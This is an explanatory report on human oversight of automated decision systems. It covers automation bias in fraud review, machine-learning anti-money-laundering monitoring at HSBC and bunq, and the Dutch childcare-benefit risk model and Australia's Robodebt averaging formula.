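In other settings, explanations have changed people's decisions, often for the worse. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. According to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people given wrong advice by an AI system make worse decisions on average than people without AI, and explanations have done little to fix this.

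In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written as persuasive prose. They asked 228 people to screen 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also read the model's written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the participants were experts and the rest were non-expert volunteers.

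Over 3,002 decisions, people who saw the recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. The written rationales made them more compliant but led to no better decisions than the recommendation alone. In this 2025 version of the paper, people made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without it.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that AI recommendations improved decisions when given alone, but not when given with rationales. People who read a rationale more often rejected entries that an expert panel would have kept. They were also less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, apparently because they read a convincing rationale instead of checking the entry themselves.

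These results may not carry over to fraud. No later event, like a cardholder's complaint, proves a decision about an innovative health project wrong, so the researchers could only compare the screeners with other experts. The rationales were also fluent prose, while the fraud analysts saw a list of six features. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the researchers think written explanations might suit fraud detection, where a firm may want its staff to be cautious. But extra caution means refusing more honest customers. In the retailer's case, LIME and SHAP instead led analysts to decline fewer orders.

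Medicine is a closer parallel, because doctors can check a diagnosis. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and members of the public assessed images of skin lesions. There too, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction sometimes did more harm than good.

### Overseers who saw the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a loan or a job twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sums task and decided how much of a loan to pay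 back, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

The professionals either decided alone or received advice from one of two models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The "fair" model ignored both. Everyone who received advice also saw an explanation based on LIME, which marked each of an applicant's characteristics with pluses or minuses. In one example from the generic model, "male" had two pluses and "female" had two minuses. The researchers also told participants that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate.

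The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, even though they could see the objectionable reason next to the recommendation. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made any difference. Participants who trusted the generic model also had a financial motive to follow it, because they earned more when their chosen applicant did well, and gender and nationality had made that model more accurate.

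Removing gender and nationality from the model reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias. Participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country and could overrule the fair model to select them. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

In a different experiment, people did react to signs of bias. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant factors. Yet they were no more accurate when they did so. Seeing that a model used a suspect feature did not help them judge whether a particular recommendation was wrong.

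Warning people about automation bias may not achieve much either. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study received a more specific warning than most overseers will get, and it did not make them less likely to follow the biased model. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of the EU naming the bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI. Those rules cover credit scoring but not fraud detection, which the act exempts from the high-risk category.

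### What reviewers need besides an explanation

People have good reason to skip an explanation that is as hard to check as the decision itself. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. A list of six weighted features is no simpler for a fraud analyst, who still has to read the order to judge whether the features matter. A note that the delivery address appeared in three earlier frauds, with links to those cases, might be easier to check.

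In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the retailer's analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions and whether the information was accurate. They also suggested rearranging the screen around the important details so that they would not have to scan the whole order.

Explanations take up reviewers' time. If the bank in the profile sent all 3,930 flagged payments to analysts working at the speeds in the second experiment, it would need seven people on eight-hour days to review them using the score alone, and about nine if they also read SHAP charts. A bank that added the charts without adding staff would leave its analysts less time for other checks.

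New evidence may help analysts more than a better explanation of the evidence they already have. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the score did little to reduce losses because the model and the analysts were picking up the same signals in the same data. An explanation only repeats some of that data, while a senior analyst who phones the customer learns something that was not in the data. For this reason, the researchers assumed that escalated orders always ended in the right decision, which is generous, though the principle that new evidence improves decisions is sound.

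A reviewer's authority to overrule a model means little if exercising it hurts their career. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put the company first when its interests conflicted with fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. If managers count every fraudulent payment a fraud analyst releases but not the honest customers the analyst turns away, the analyst faces a similar pressure, and the safest course is to agree with every alert.

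The order in which reviewers see information also matters. *To Trust or to Think* found that people rely less on wrong advice if the system makes them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before revealing the AI's. The bank's analysts could record a view from the payment details before seeing the score. Reviews would take longer, so the bank might reserve this approach for large payments or a random sample.

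Finally, analysts need to find out when they were wrong, including when they upheld a block on an honest customer who never complained. The bank can show them by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the queue, or by contacting a sample of customers whose payments stayed blocked after review.

With that information, the bank can also tell whether its analysts add anything to the model. Suppose they review 1,000 alerts, of which 290 are legitimate payments, and overrule the model on 50. If they picked those 50 at random, they would be right about 15 times. If they were right 40 times, they are noticing something the model missed, though they still left 250 legitimate payments blocked. The analysts agreed with the model 95% of the time in both cases, so the bank can't use the agreement rate to tell them apart.

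Jain and colleagues suggest retraining the model on the analysts' decisions. The bank should be careful about doing this, because if the analysts have mostly been copying the score, the model will be trained on its own scores, and each round of retraining will make its mistakes look better supported.

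## Money-laundering monitoring: replacing rules with learned models

Banks must look for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income, and report what they suspect. Nobody complains when they miss it, whereas cardholders usually report thefts that a card-fraud team misses. Banks have traditionally monitored for laundering with fixed rules that anyone could read, but some are now replacing these rules with models that few people can follow.

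### From a cash deposit to a closed account

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Some criminals therefore split large sums into smaller deposits, which is itself a crime, known as structuring. Banks write rules to catch it. Suppose a rule flags any customer who makes three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within ten days. If a restaurant owner deposits $9,200, $8,900 and $9,400 in cash over eight days, the bank's software raises an alert.

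The analyst who opens the alert can see at once which rule the deposits triggered, and compares them with what the bank knows about the restaurant, such as its expected turnover, its earlier alerts and the accounts it pays. If the deposits fit a busy restaurant, the analyst closes the alert and records why. If they don't, an investigator examines the whole account and may ask the owner for till receipts. Some firms are starting to give the analyst's first review to AI agents.

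If the bank still suspects a crime, it normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The investigator describes the transactions and explains why they are suspicious, but does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Filing a report does not oblige the bank to close the customer's account, but keeping a customer it has reported several times may be hard to justify to a supervisor.

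People need reasons at every stage of this process. An alert triggered by a rule comes with the first reason, but an analyst given only a risk score of 0.93 doesn't know where to start.

### Why readable rules raise so many false alarms

American Banker's *When AI suspects money laundering, banks struggle to explain why* quotes Ashvin Parmar of the consulting firm Capgemini, who says that rules "left clear logs" of what triggered each decision. But banks may have hundreds of rules, which makes them slow to update and produces many false positives.

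The false positives come partly from the number of rules. Suppose a bank with a million customers has 100 rules, each of which wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand each month. If the rules worked independently, they would together flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of honest customers, and the bank would have to clear about 95,000 people every month. Real rules overlap, so the true number would be lower, but rules that each look reasonable can still together flag more customers than the bank can review.

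Banks rarely publish the share of their alerts that are false positives, but HSBC has published enough to calculate a minimum for its old system. In an article on Google Cloud's blog, HSBC says that its new model finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as the old system with 60% fewer alerts. Even at the low end, finding twice as much with 40% of the alerts makes each alert five times as likely to be genuine. That likelihood cannot exceed 100%, so at most 20% of the old alerts were genuine and at least 80% were false positives, assuming HSBC counted alerts and suspicious activity the same way for both systems.

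### HSBC's model

HSBC built the new system, Dynamic Risk Assessment, with Google. In a profile of the bank published by the research firm Celent, Katkov (2023) says that large banks were mostly adding machine learning to their rules, while HSBC made it the main method of detection. The system went live in Britain in 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore in 2022.

Each month in Britain, HSBC analyses the previous 24 months of activity, covering 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts. Its model scores customers instead of checking single payments against fixed limits, so it could weigh a restaurant's deposits against two years of trading and the behaviour of the accounts the restaurant pays. The analysis used to take about a month and now takes a few days.

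According to Katkov, the system has repeatedly found networks of suspicious customers working together, including money mules, who pass criminal money through their own accounts. It has also found misuse of business loans without a model designed to look for it, whereas a fixed rule can catch only patterns that someone has already thought of.

Investigators see the results in an interface that includes explanations of the risk scores and information about connected customers, which HSBC says gives investigators a head start. Katkov does not describe what the explanations look like or report any test of their faithfulness. HSBC does test how well the system detects suspicious activity, and will not launch it in a new country until it has outperformed the old system there.

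HSBC and Google have described the results in different ways. Google Cloud (2023) announced that alert volumes had fallen by more than 60%. But HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* claims 60% fewer false positive cases, and Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, says the software eliminates over 60% of false positives, "as measured by HSBC". These claims differ because alert volumes include genuine cases as well as false positives. Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were genuine, and the new one finds twice as many genuine cases. If alerts fell by 60%, the new system would raise 400, including 300 false positives. If false positives fell by 60%, it would raise 480, including 380 false positives.

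| | Old system | New system, if alerts fell by 60% | New system, if false positives fell by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| False positives | 950 | 300 | 380 |
| Total alerts | 1,000 | 400 | 480 |
| Precision | 5% | 25% | 21% |

On either reading, the model is a large improvement, but at least three-quarters of its alerts are still false. If only 2% of the old alerts had been genuine, a fivefold improvement would leave 90% of the new ones false. HSBC and Google published ratios without the underlying counts, so readers cannot tell how many innocent customers the bank still investigates.

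The published figures also do not show how well an interpretable model would have done with the same data. In 2025, Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, told a conference that the bank was finding more than twice as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as with its rules, and four times faster. But Ranatunga added that this was "not just because of the machine learning capability" (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*). Some of the gain may have come from better data or working methods.

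More reports do not necessarily mean that HSBC caught more criminals. If high scores make investigators more suspicious, investigators will file more reports even if the customers are no guiltier than before. HSBC and Google also have an interest in the system's reputation. Google sells it to other banks, and HSBC has since announced a wider, multi-year AI partnership with Google.

### Why banks seldom learn whether they were right

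A bank has trouble judging a monitoring model by its results because it often hears nothing after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). The police may take years to investigate, or may never start, so their silence does not show that the customer was innocent.

Banks therefore tend to judge a monitoring system by its conversion rate, the share of alerts that investigators turn into SARs. HSBC expects its rate to rise as it feeds results back into the model. But the conversion rate measures how often investigators agree with the model, and they may share its mistakes. Télécom Paris' *More AI, less box ticking* reports that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, raised this problem in 2021. If a bank trains a model on its own past reports without a reliable record of which were right, the model will learn the old errors.

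Laundering that nobody flags is even harder to measure, and the selective labels problem is worse here than in lending. A bank could investigate unflagged customers at random, much as a lender can test its refusals, but it would need a very large sample. Suppose one unflagged customer in 10,000 is laundering money. If the bank investigated 1,000 of them, it would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one launderer. To find ten, it would have to investigate about 100,000 customers, which would take 200,000 hours at two hours each. Even then, investigators might mistake a skilled launderer for an innocent customer.

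Investigating customers who scored just below the threshold is cheaper and can show whether the threshold is too high, but it will not reveal launderers to whom the model gives very low scores. Because outcomes provide such weak evidence, a bank has more reason to examine how a money-laundering model reaches its scores than how a card-fraud model does.

### Testing explanations on invented crimes

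Researchers can work around the lack of known outcomes by using simulated laundering. IBM has published an artificial dataset of 5,078,345 transactions among about 519,000 accounts over 18 days. It contains 5,177 laundering transactions, many of them labelled with the pattern they belong to. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, used this data to test a detection model and its explanations.

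Their model is a graph neural network, which treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them. Each layer updates the network's description of every account with information from the accounts it pays or receives payments from. The best version has three layers, so it can use information from accounts up to three payments away.

This graph network caught 69.9% of the laundering transactions with a precision of 63.8%. XGBoost, which used the same information about each payment and its two accounts but could not follow links beyond them, caught 35.9% with a precision of 46.3%. The researchers write that their model had lower precision than XGBoost, but their results table shows the opposite. They trained the graph network only once, so they could not measure how much its results vary between runs.

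Shahbazi and colleagues explained the model's predictions with GNNExplainer, which estimates how much each nearby payment affected a prediction. They took five laundering transactions from each pattern and treated the other transactions in the same laundering ring as the correct explanation. They then compared the ring transactions within the model's view with the same number of payments that GNNExplainer ranked highest. The score was the number of payments on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With ten payments on each list and four matches, the score would be 4 ÷ 16, or 25%.

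The average was 21.4%, compared with 1.0% for random payments. The model's attention weights, which determine how much each neighbouring account counts in the calculation, scored 10.5%. For a ring with ten other payments in view, 21.4% corresponds to three or four correct payments and six or seven irrelevant ones. Results varied widely between patterns.

| Pattern | How the money moves | Share of the ring in the model's view | Average score |
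|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Between accounts in no fixed shape | 54% | 48.0% |
| Fan-in | From many accounts into one | 100% | 34.8% |
| Scatter-gather | From one account through many to another | 100% | 19.7% |
| Cycle | Back to the account where it started | 88% | 18.3% |
| Fan-out | From one account to many | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gather-scatter | From many accounts into one, then out to many | 100% | 8.1% |
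| Stack | Through several layers of accounts | 24% | 4.1% |

The explanations failed almost completely on the stack pattern. Shahbazi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's limited range, since about three-quarters of each ring lay too many steps away. In the bipartite pattern, the whole ring was out of range, so they could not score the explanations.

The model's limited view cannot fully explain the low score on stacks, because the researchers counted only the part of the ring that was in the model's input. With most of the ring missing, the model may have relied on something else, such as the amount or currency of the payment. A faithful explanation would then omit the ring and score low. The test measures whether an explanation identifies the crime, not whether it matches the model's computation.

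IBM's data includes payments among 20,053 banks, but a real bank normally sees only the payments its own customers make and receive. If the next layer of a stack is at another bank, no explanation method can identify it.

Shahbazi and colleagues also tested a procedure for separating confident predictions from cases that need human review. At their main setting, it confidently labelled 14.56% of the 1,237,769 test transactions, or about 180,000, as illicit. Only 2,094 transactions in the test set were illicit, so almost 99% of those labels were wrong. The procedure is designed to catch at least 90% of the laundering, and it did, but it doesn't guarantee that a transaction labelled illicit is probably illicit. A bank that investigated every transaction with that label would overwhelm its investigators.

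A bank may be able to catch some patterns without an opaque model. Shahbazi and colleagues cite GARG-AML, an interpretable score for smurfing, in which launderers spread money across many accounts. It matched or beat tree-based and graph models in some comparisons. In another study they cite, researchers kept a rule-based system and used a graph model only to sort its alerts, which removed a third of the false positives and kept 98.8% of the true positives. Investigators could still see the rule behind each alert they received, but the graph model's reasons for dismissing the others were opaque.

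### bunq and the Dutch central bank

The online bank bunq took its supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), to court over the use of data analysis in place of older methods. Dutch law requires a bank to establish what a customer wants an account for. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, DNB insisted that bunq ask every new customer. Instead, bunq assumed that new customers would behave like most of its existing ones and gave them a "regular user profile" it had built with data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the profile's limits: an age of 18 to 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. If customers went outside the profile, bunq asked them questions.

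In 2019, DNB ordered bunq to change its methods. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, DNB argued, among other things, that bunq found out what an account was for only after watching how the customer used it, and that a bank could not spot unusual behaviour if it gave its retail customers the same profile.

The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal rejected both objections on 18 October 2022. It held that the law does not prescribe a method for establishing an account's purpose. It also held that a reasoned assumption about the purpose could be enough to assess the risks, and that bunq could monitor customers against that assumption.

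On the same day, bunq (2022) told its customers that the tribunal had "ruled firmly in favor of our technology-driven philosophy". DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) instead emphasised the breaches the tribunal had confirmed. bunq had not properly investigated where some customers' money came from or established who ultimately owned some business customers. It had also broken the rules on politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and those close to them).

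The ruling allows banks to infer some things they could have asked about, but it is weak support for opaque models because a profile of an age range and limits on payments and balances is easy to read, even if bunq used AI to choose the numbers.

A later dispute was more about opacity. In May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for poor monitoring of four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. By then, bunq was using both rules and machine learning. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), the bank could not show why it had reported some transactions to the authorities but not others with similar characteristics.

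DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision rejecting bunq's objection to the fine, reports that the system raised no alerts for one young customer with a striking pattern of transactions. For two other customers, it missed some payments but flagged others that were sometimes much smaller. Analysts had also closed alerts without explanation.

bunq replied that no system catches everything, and that it could miss fewer suspicious payments only by flagging more innocent ones. It also argued that a missing note did not prove that nobody had reviewed an alert. Its analysts reviewed some alerts in batches and did not record an assessment for each one. When they did give a reason for closing an alert, they picked it from a standard list, to keep their records uniform.

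DNB accepted that no system is perfect, but said that analysts who looked at the customer's whole history would have noticed the missed payments, and that bunq could then have improved its system. DNB also held that a bank bears the risk of its poor records. When bunq later produced lists of batches, DNB could not match them to the alerts it already knew about. One batch that supposedly contained ten alerts listed the same alert twice and gave no explanation for any of them. bunq appealed the decision in November 2025.

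DNB found these faults without knowing which transactions were laundering. It looked for similar payments that bunq had treated differently and asked why. A bank can run the same check on its own model, even if it never learns which ones were laundering. But consistency is not enough, because a system that ignored every suspicious payment would also be consistent.

An interpretable model could have helped bunq explain why a payment raised no alert, but it would not have supplied the reasons that analysts failed to write down. Part of the problem, as at Earnest, was what staff recorded after the model had run. Earnest's drop-down menu omitted some of the real reasons for refusing loans.

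### What the rules ask of a bank

International standard-setters want banks to use machine learning and to understand it. FATF's *Opportunities and Challenges of New Technologies for AML/CFT* lists fewer false positives and less manual work among the benefits of machine learning. According to Télécom Paris, however, FATF's 2021 report treats the lack of explainability in black-box models as a major concern because assessing how accurately they identify suspicious activity becomes harder. The report also mentions the difficulty of deciding how much error is acceptable.

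The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 sets more specific conditions, due to apply from July 2027. Article 76 allows banks to make automated decisions, including with AI, if the decisions use only data collected for the banks' checks on customers. Decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to make the checks on a customer stricter or looser, need "meaningful human intervention". Customers can ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a suspicion report.

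The regulation does not require an interpretable model. A bank could use HSBC's system to score customers as long as a person was meaningfully involved in any decision to close an account. The hard part will be deciding what involvement counts as meaningful.

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, but does not specify what kind of model they may use. In 2026, FinCEN proposed moving these programmes away from "check-the-box" compliance and towards effectiveness against actual risks, according to a news item alongside AMLP Forum's *FATF publishes annual report 2022-23*. The change might encourage banks to adopt better models, but they would still have to prove their programmes were effective without knowing how much laundering they miss.

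American Banker found in 2023 that US regulators expected banks to record how they trained their money-laundering models and why they changed thresholds, and to test the models with different inputs. Banks and regulators disagreed about whether banks had to revalidate a model after every change. Banking Exchange's *Regulators Reviewing Money-Laundering, Artificial Intelligence Rules* reports that supervisors asked banks in 2021 how they applied general guidance on models to money-laundering monitoring. Supervisors have since rescinded the statement that contained this request. Regulators were less demanding about fraud detection, which they regarded as a way for banks to limit their own losses, and typically did not ask banks to explain their fraud models.

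### What a bank may tell the customer

Even a bank that fully understands its model may not be allowed to tell customers why it flagged them. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) about them, or to reveal anything that would show the report exists. This ban on "tipping off", which has counterparts in other countries, is meant to stop suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence.

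A bank has to refuse to tell any customer whether it has reported them, including customers who have done nothing wrong. If it reassured everyone it had not reported, anyone who got no answer would know that a report existed.

The ban covers the report but not every fact about the account, so the bank can still ask the restaurant owner where the cash came from. An honest owner can then send in till receipts. The investigator has to word the question carefully to avoid revealing a suspicion.

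In one Dutch case, the bank bunq closed a customer's account immediately because of unusual activity. When the customer asked why, the bank cited article 23 of the Dutch anti-money-laundering act, which imposes a duty of secrecy. Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, upheld at least part of the customer's claim in a non-binding ruling.

In another case, bunq told the customer more. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2026-0212* (2026) recounts that the bank contacted the customer through its support chat on the day it noticed a problem. It said it was concerned about transactions with high-risk parties, including crypto exchanges, and warned that it could close the account if they continued. The customer learned what to change, but not whether the bank had filed a report.

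Questioning a customer gives the bank evidence it can later use to defend its decision. Rabobank closed a customer's account after the customer answered its questions during a review. The customer complained to Kifid, which found the answers inadequate and rejected the complaint. The bank could justify the closure by what the customer had and had not told it, regardless of what prompted the review.

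A customer who knows their account is being closed can at least complain, but one who is wrongly reported and keeps their account may never find out, and so cannot correct the mistake. Only the bank's reviewers and the authorities can check whether the report was justified, and they need the investigator to have recorded the reasons.

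## Welfare-fraud detection: an unexplained score, a simple formula and an interpretable model

Banks rarely publish anything about the customers they wrongly suspect, but parliaments, courts and journalists can force public agencies that check benefit claims to open their files. The Dutch tax authority gave childcare benefit applications a risk score that it did not explain to its own reviewers. Australia calculated benefit debts with a formula simple enough to work out by hand, and Amsterdam tested an interpretable model on welfare applicants. In each case, somebody in the organisation could see how the system worked, and it still treated people unfairly.

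### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of their childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for low earners. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the tax authority, pays in advance and works out the final amount later. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a risk model to choose which new applications and changes its staff would check before paying. The model also covered rent benefit, with separate scores.

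According to the finance ministry's 2021 letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*), staff trained the model on past applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. Every month, the model gave each application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of errors. More than 90% scored below 0.2. Toeslagen sent the highest-scoring applications to reviewers, and how many it sent depended on how many reviewers were free. The same application could therefore go unreviewed in a month when fewer reviewers were free.

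The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published the details in its 2020 investigation report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The score came from a scorecard much like a lender's, with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, that each added or subtracted points. Anyone with the scorecard and an application could have worked out what had raised the score, but Toeslagen told its reviewers neither the score nor the reasons for it.

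The scorecards suggest that the model learned in the sense that staff regularly retrained it on new examples, which produced a new scorecard they could read. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) instead calls the model a black box with a self-learning algorithm that changed without explicit programming. Reviewers and parents could not follow the model because Toeslagen chose to withhold the reasons from them, so simpler mathematics would not have helped them.

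A reviewer who knew that the distance to the nursery had raised the score could have asked the parent about it. Without that information, reviewers checked the application against the legal conditions and asked for documents if something looked wrong. One possible advantage of hiding the score was that reviewers could not simply defer to it. They left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the childcare cases they received.

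### How nationality entered the score

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Toeslagen included it partly because of a recent fraud in which a gang brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, being foreign scored nine points higher than being Dutch, though this alone could not put an application among the riskiest.

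A foreign parent's right to childcare benefit depends on living in the Netherlands lawfully. The model had no indicator for lawful residence and treated all foreigners as riskier, including those entitled to the benefit. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this unlawful and discriminatory. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other misuses of nationality data. The minister accepted the findings.

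The scorecards made the use of nationality easy to prove, but the data protection authority first had to obtain them. In April 2017, it received a tip that Toeslagen was checking foreign applicants more often. In July, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen conceded that the tax authority's earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete only when investigators visited in April 2019.

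By then, Toeslagen had removed the indicator from the childcare model, in October 2018, because it no longer helped predict errors. If it had remained predictive, routine monitoring of the model's accuracy would have given staff no reason to remove it. The deputy ombudsman had questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After receiving an explanation, the deputy ombudsman accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design, but warned that they could be in practice.

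The model also contained a less obvious clue to nationality. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), another indicator measured how long an applicant had held a citizen service number, and so how long they had been in the country. The indicator was easy to understand, and the ministry had included it in documents it sent to parliament in 2021. But the ministry drew attention to it only in 2022, after comparing the people reviewed with everyone who received the benefits and finding that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

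### Harm from the model, the law and officials

Selection by the model delayed a parent's payment, sometimes by months, and the delay could itself cause hardship. Whether the parent then lost the benefit depended on the law and the reviewer.

Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that it could stop and reclaim the whole benefit if information was missing or a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own share of the costs. If two families each had a childcare bill of €12,000 and left €100 of their share unpaid, a high-earning family that had received a third of the bill would have to repay €4,000, while a low-earning family that had received 96% would have to repay €11,520. According to Amnesty International, people whom officials had labelled as fraudsters also lost the right to repay in instalments if they owed more than €3,000, because Toeslagen automatically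 assumed intent or gross negligence.

Officials also made errors. They lost documents, and sometimes cut a benefit because they thought papers were missing when the parent had sent them. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. A government analysis, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, gives the results for the 26,054 childcare cases that the model selected from 2014 to 2019.

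| Result of the review | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 6,155 | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 1,813 | 7% |

The model would have a precision of 63% if every stopped or reduced benefit counted as an error found, which is excellent by the standards of fraud detection. But in many cases the benefit may have been stopped only because a parent did not answer a letter. Officials asked for documents in 18,306 of these cases and received none in 7,946.

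Toeslagen then used the reviewed cases to retrain the model. If an official had wrongly stopped a benefit, the application could enter the training data as incorrect and raise the model's risk scores for similar parents. Over the years, Toeslagen also had staff review some randomly chosen applications, but this could not solve the problem because those reviewers worked under the same strict rules.

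A later government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), tested whether reviewers were harsher on people the model had selected. It compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 that Toeslagen had selected in other ways, and found no sign of harsher treatment. When parents sent an incomplete reply or none, officials reminded 71 of the 221 selected by the childcare model, but only 14 of the 197 in the comparison group.

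The comparison has weaknesses. The childcare comparison group consisted of people with high benefits, whom Toeslagen already considered risky, and the rent group proved unsuitable. Toeslagen's own staff collected the data, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The study also did not examine whether the model had selected the right people. Its results fit the view that the law and officials made the reviews harsh, while the model influenced who was reviewed.

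The model probably played no part in most victims' troubles. It selected 20,022 people for childcare reviews, and the government later recognised 4,451 of them as victims of the scandal. By June 2021 the government had already compensated 19,000 parents, so the model had selected fewer than a quarter of the victims, leaving aside 2013, for which records are incomplete. Officials could also discriminate without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

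Toeslagen did use the scores elsewhere, however. In 2022, the Ministerie van Financiën admitted that staff had added them to other inquiries, including fraud investigations, contrary to what it had told parliament a few months earlier. The consulting firm PwC later found that sharing scores with outside partners had not directly led to benefits being cut or stopped. That is some reassurance about money, but it does not excuse the discrimination, since a foreign parent who kept the full benefit had still faced a higher chance of a review because of their nationality.

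Toeslagen planned a replacement that would give the reasons the earlier system did not, and tried it on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021. It used fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, so the reviewer would know which sign had triggered the check and would tell the applicant. These explanations would have helped honest parents correct mistakes, but they would not have protected a parent who had underpaid by €100 from the severity of the law.

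### Robodebt's simple formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula rather than a trained model. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the tax office's figures. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, typically a year, so the scheme used income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

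Suppose a student receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from July to December and earns nothing. The student then graduates, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the student earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, people on the benefit can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above that.

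| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$75 | None claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | A$425 | A$0 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment totals A$5,525. The student owes nothing, because the wages came after the benefit had stopped. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

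Averaging can also miss money that people do owe. Suppose someone on the benefit all year earns A$600 every other fortnight and reports none of it. The true overpayment is A$225 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,925. The formula averages the income to A$300 a fortnight, which gives an overpayment of A$75 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$1,950. The method was therefore unfair to some people and too generous to others, and checking it against a single set of payslips would have shown this.

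### Why nobody corrected the formula for years

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to the commission's report (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

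Many people noticed the fault. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected the use of averaging. But a tribunal that cancels one person's debt does not stop the government from sending the same notice to someone else, so the scheme could lose repeatedly and still collect from everyone who did not appeal.

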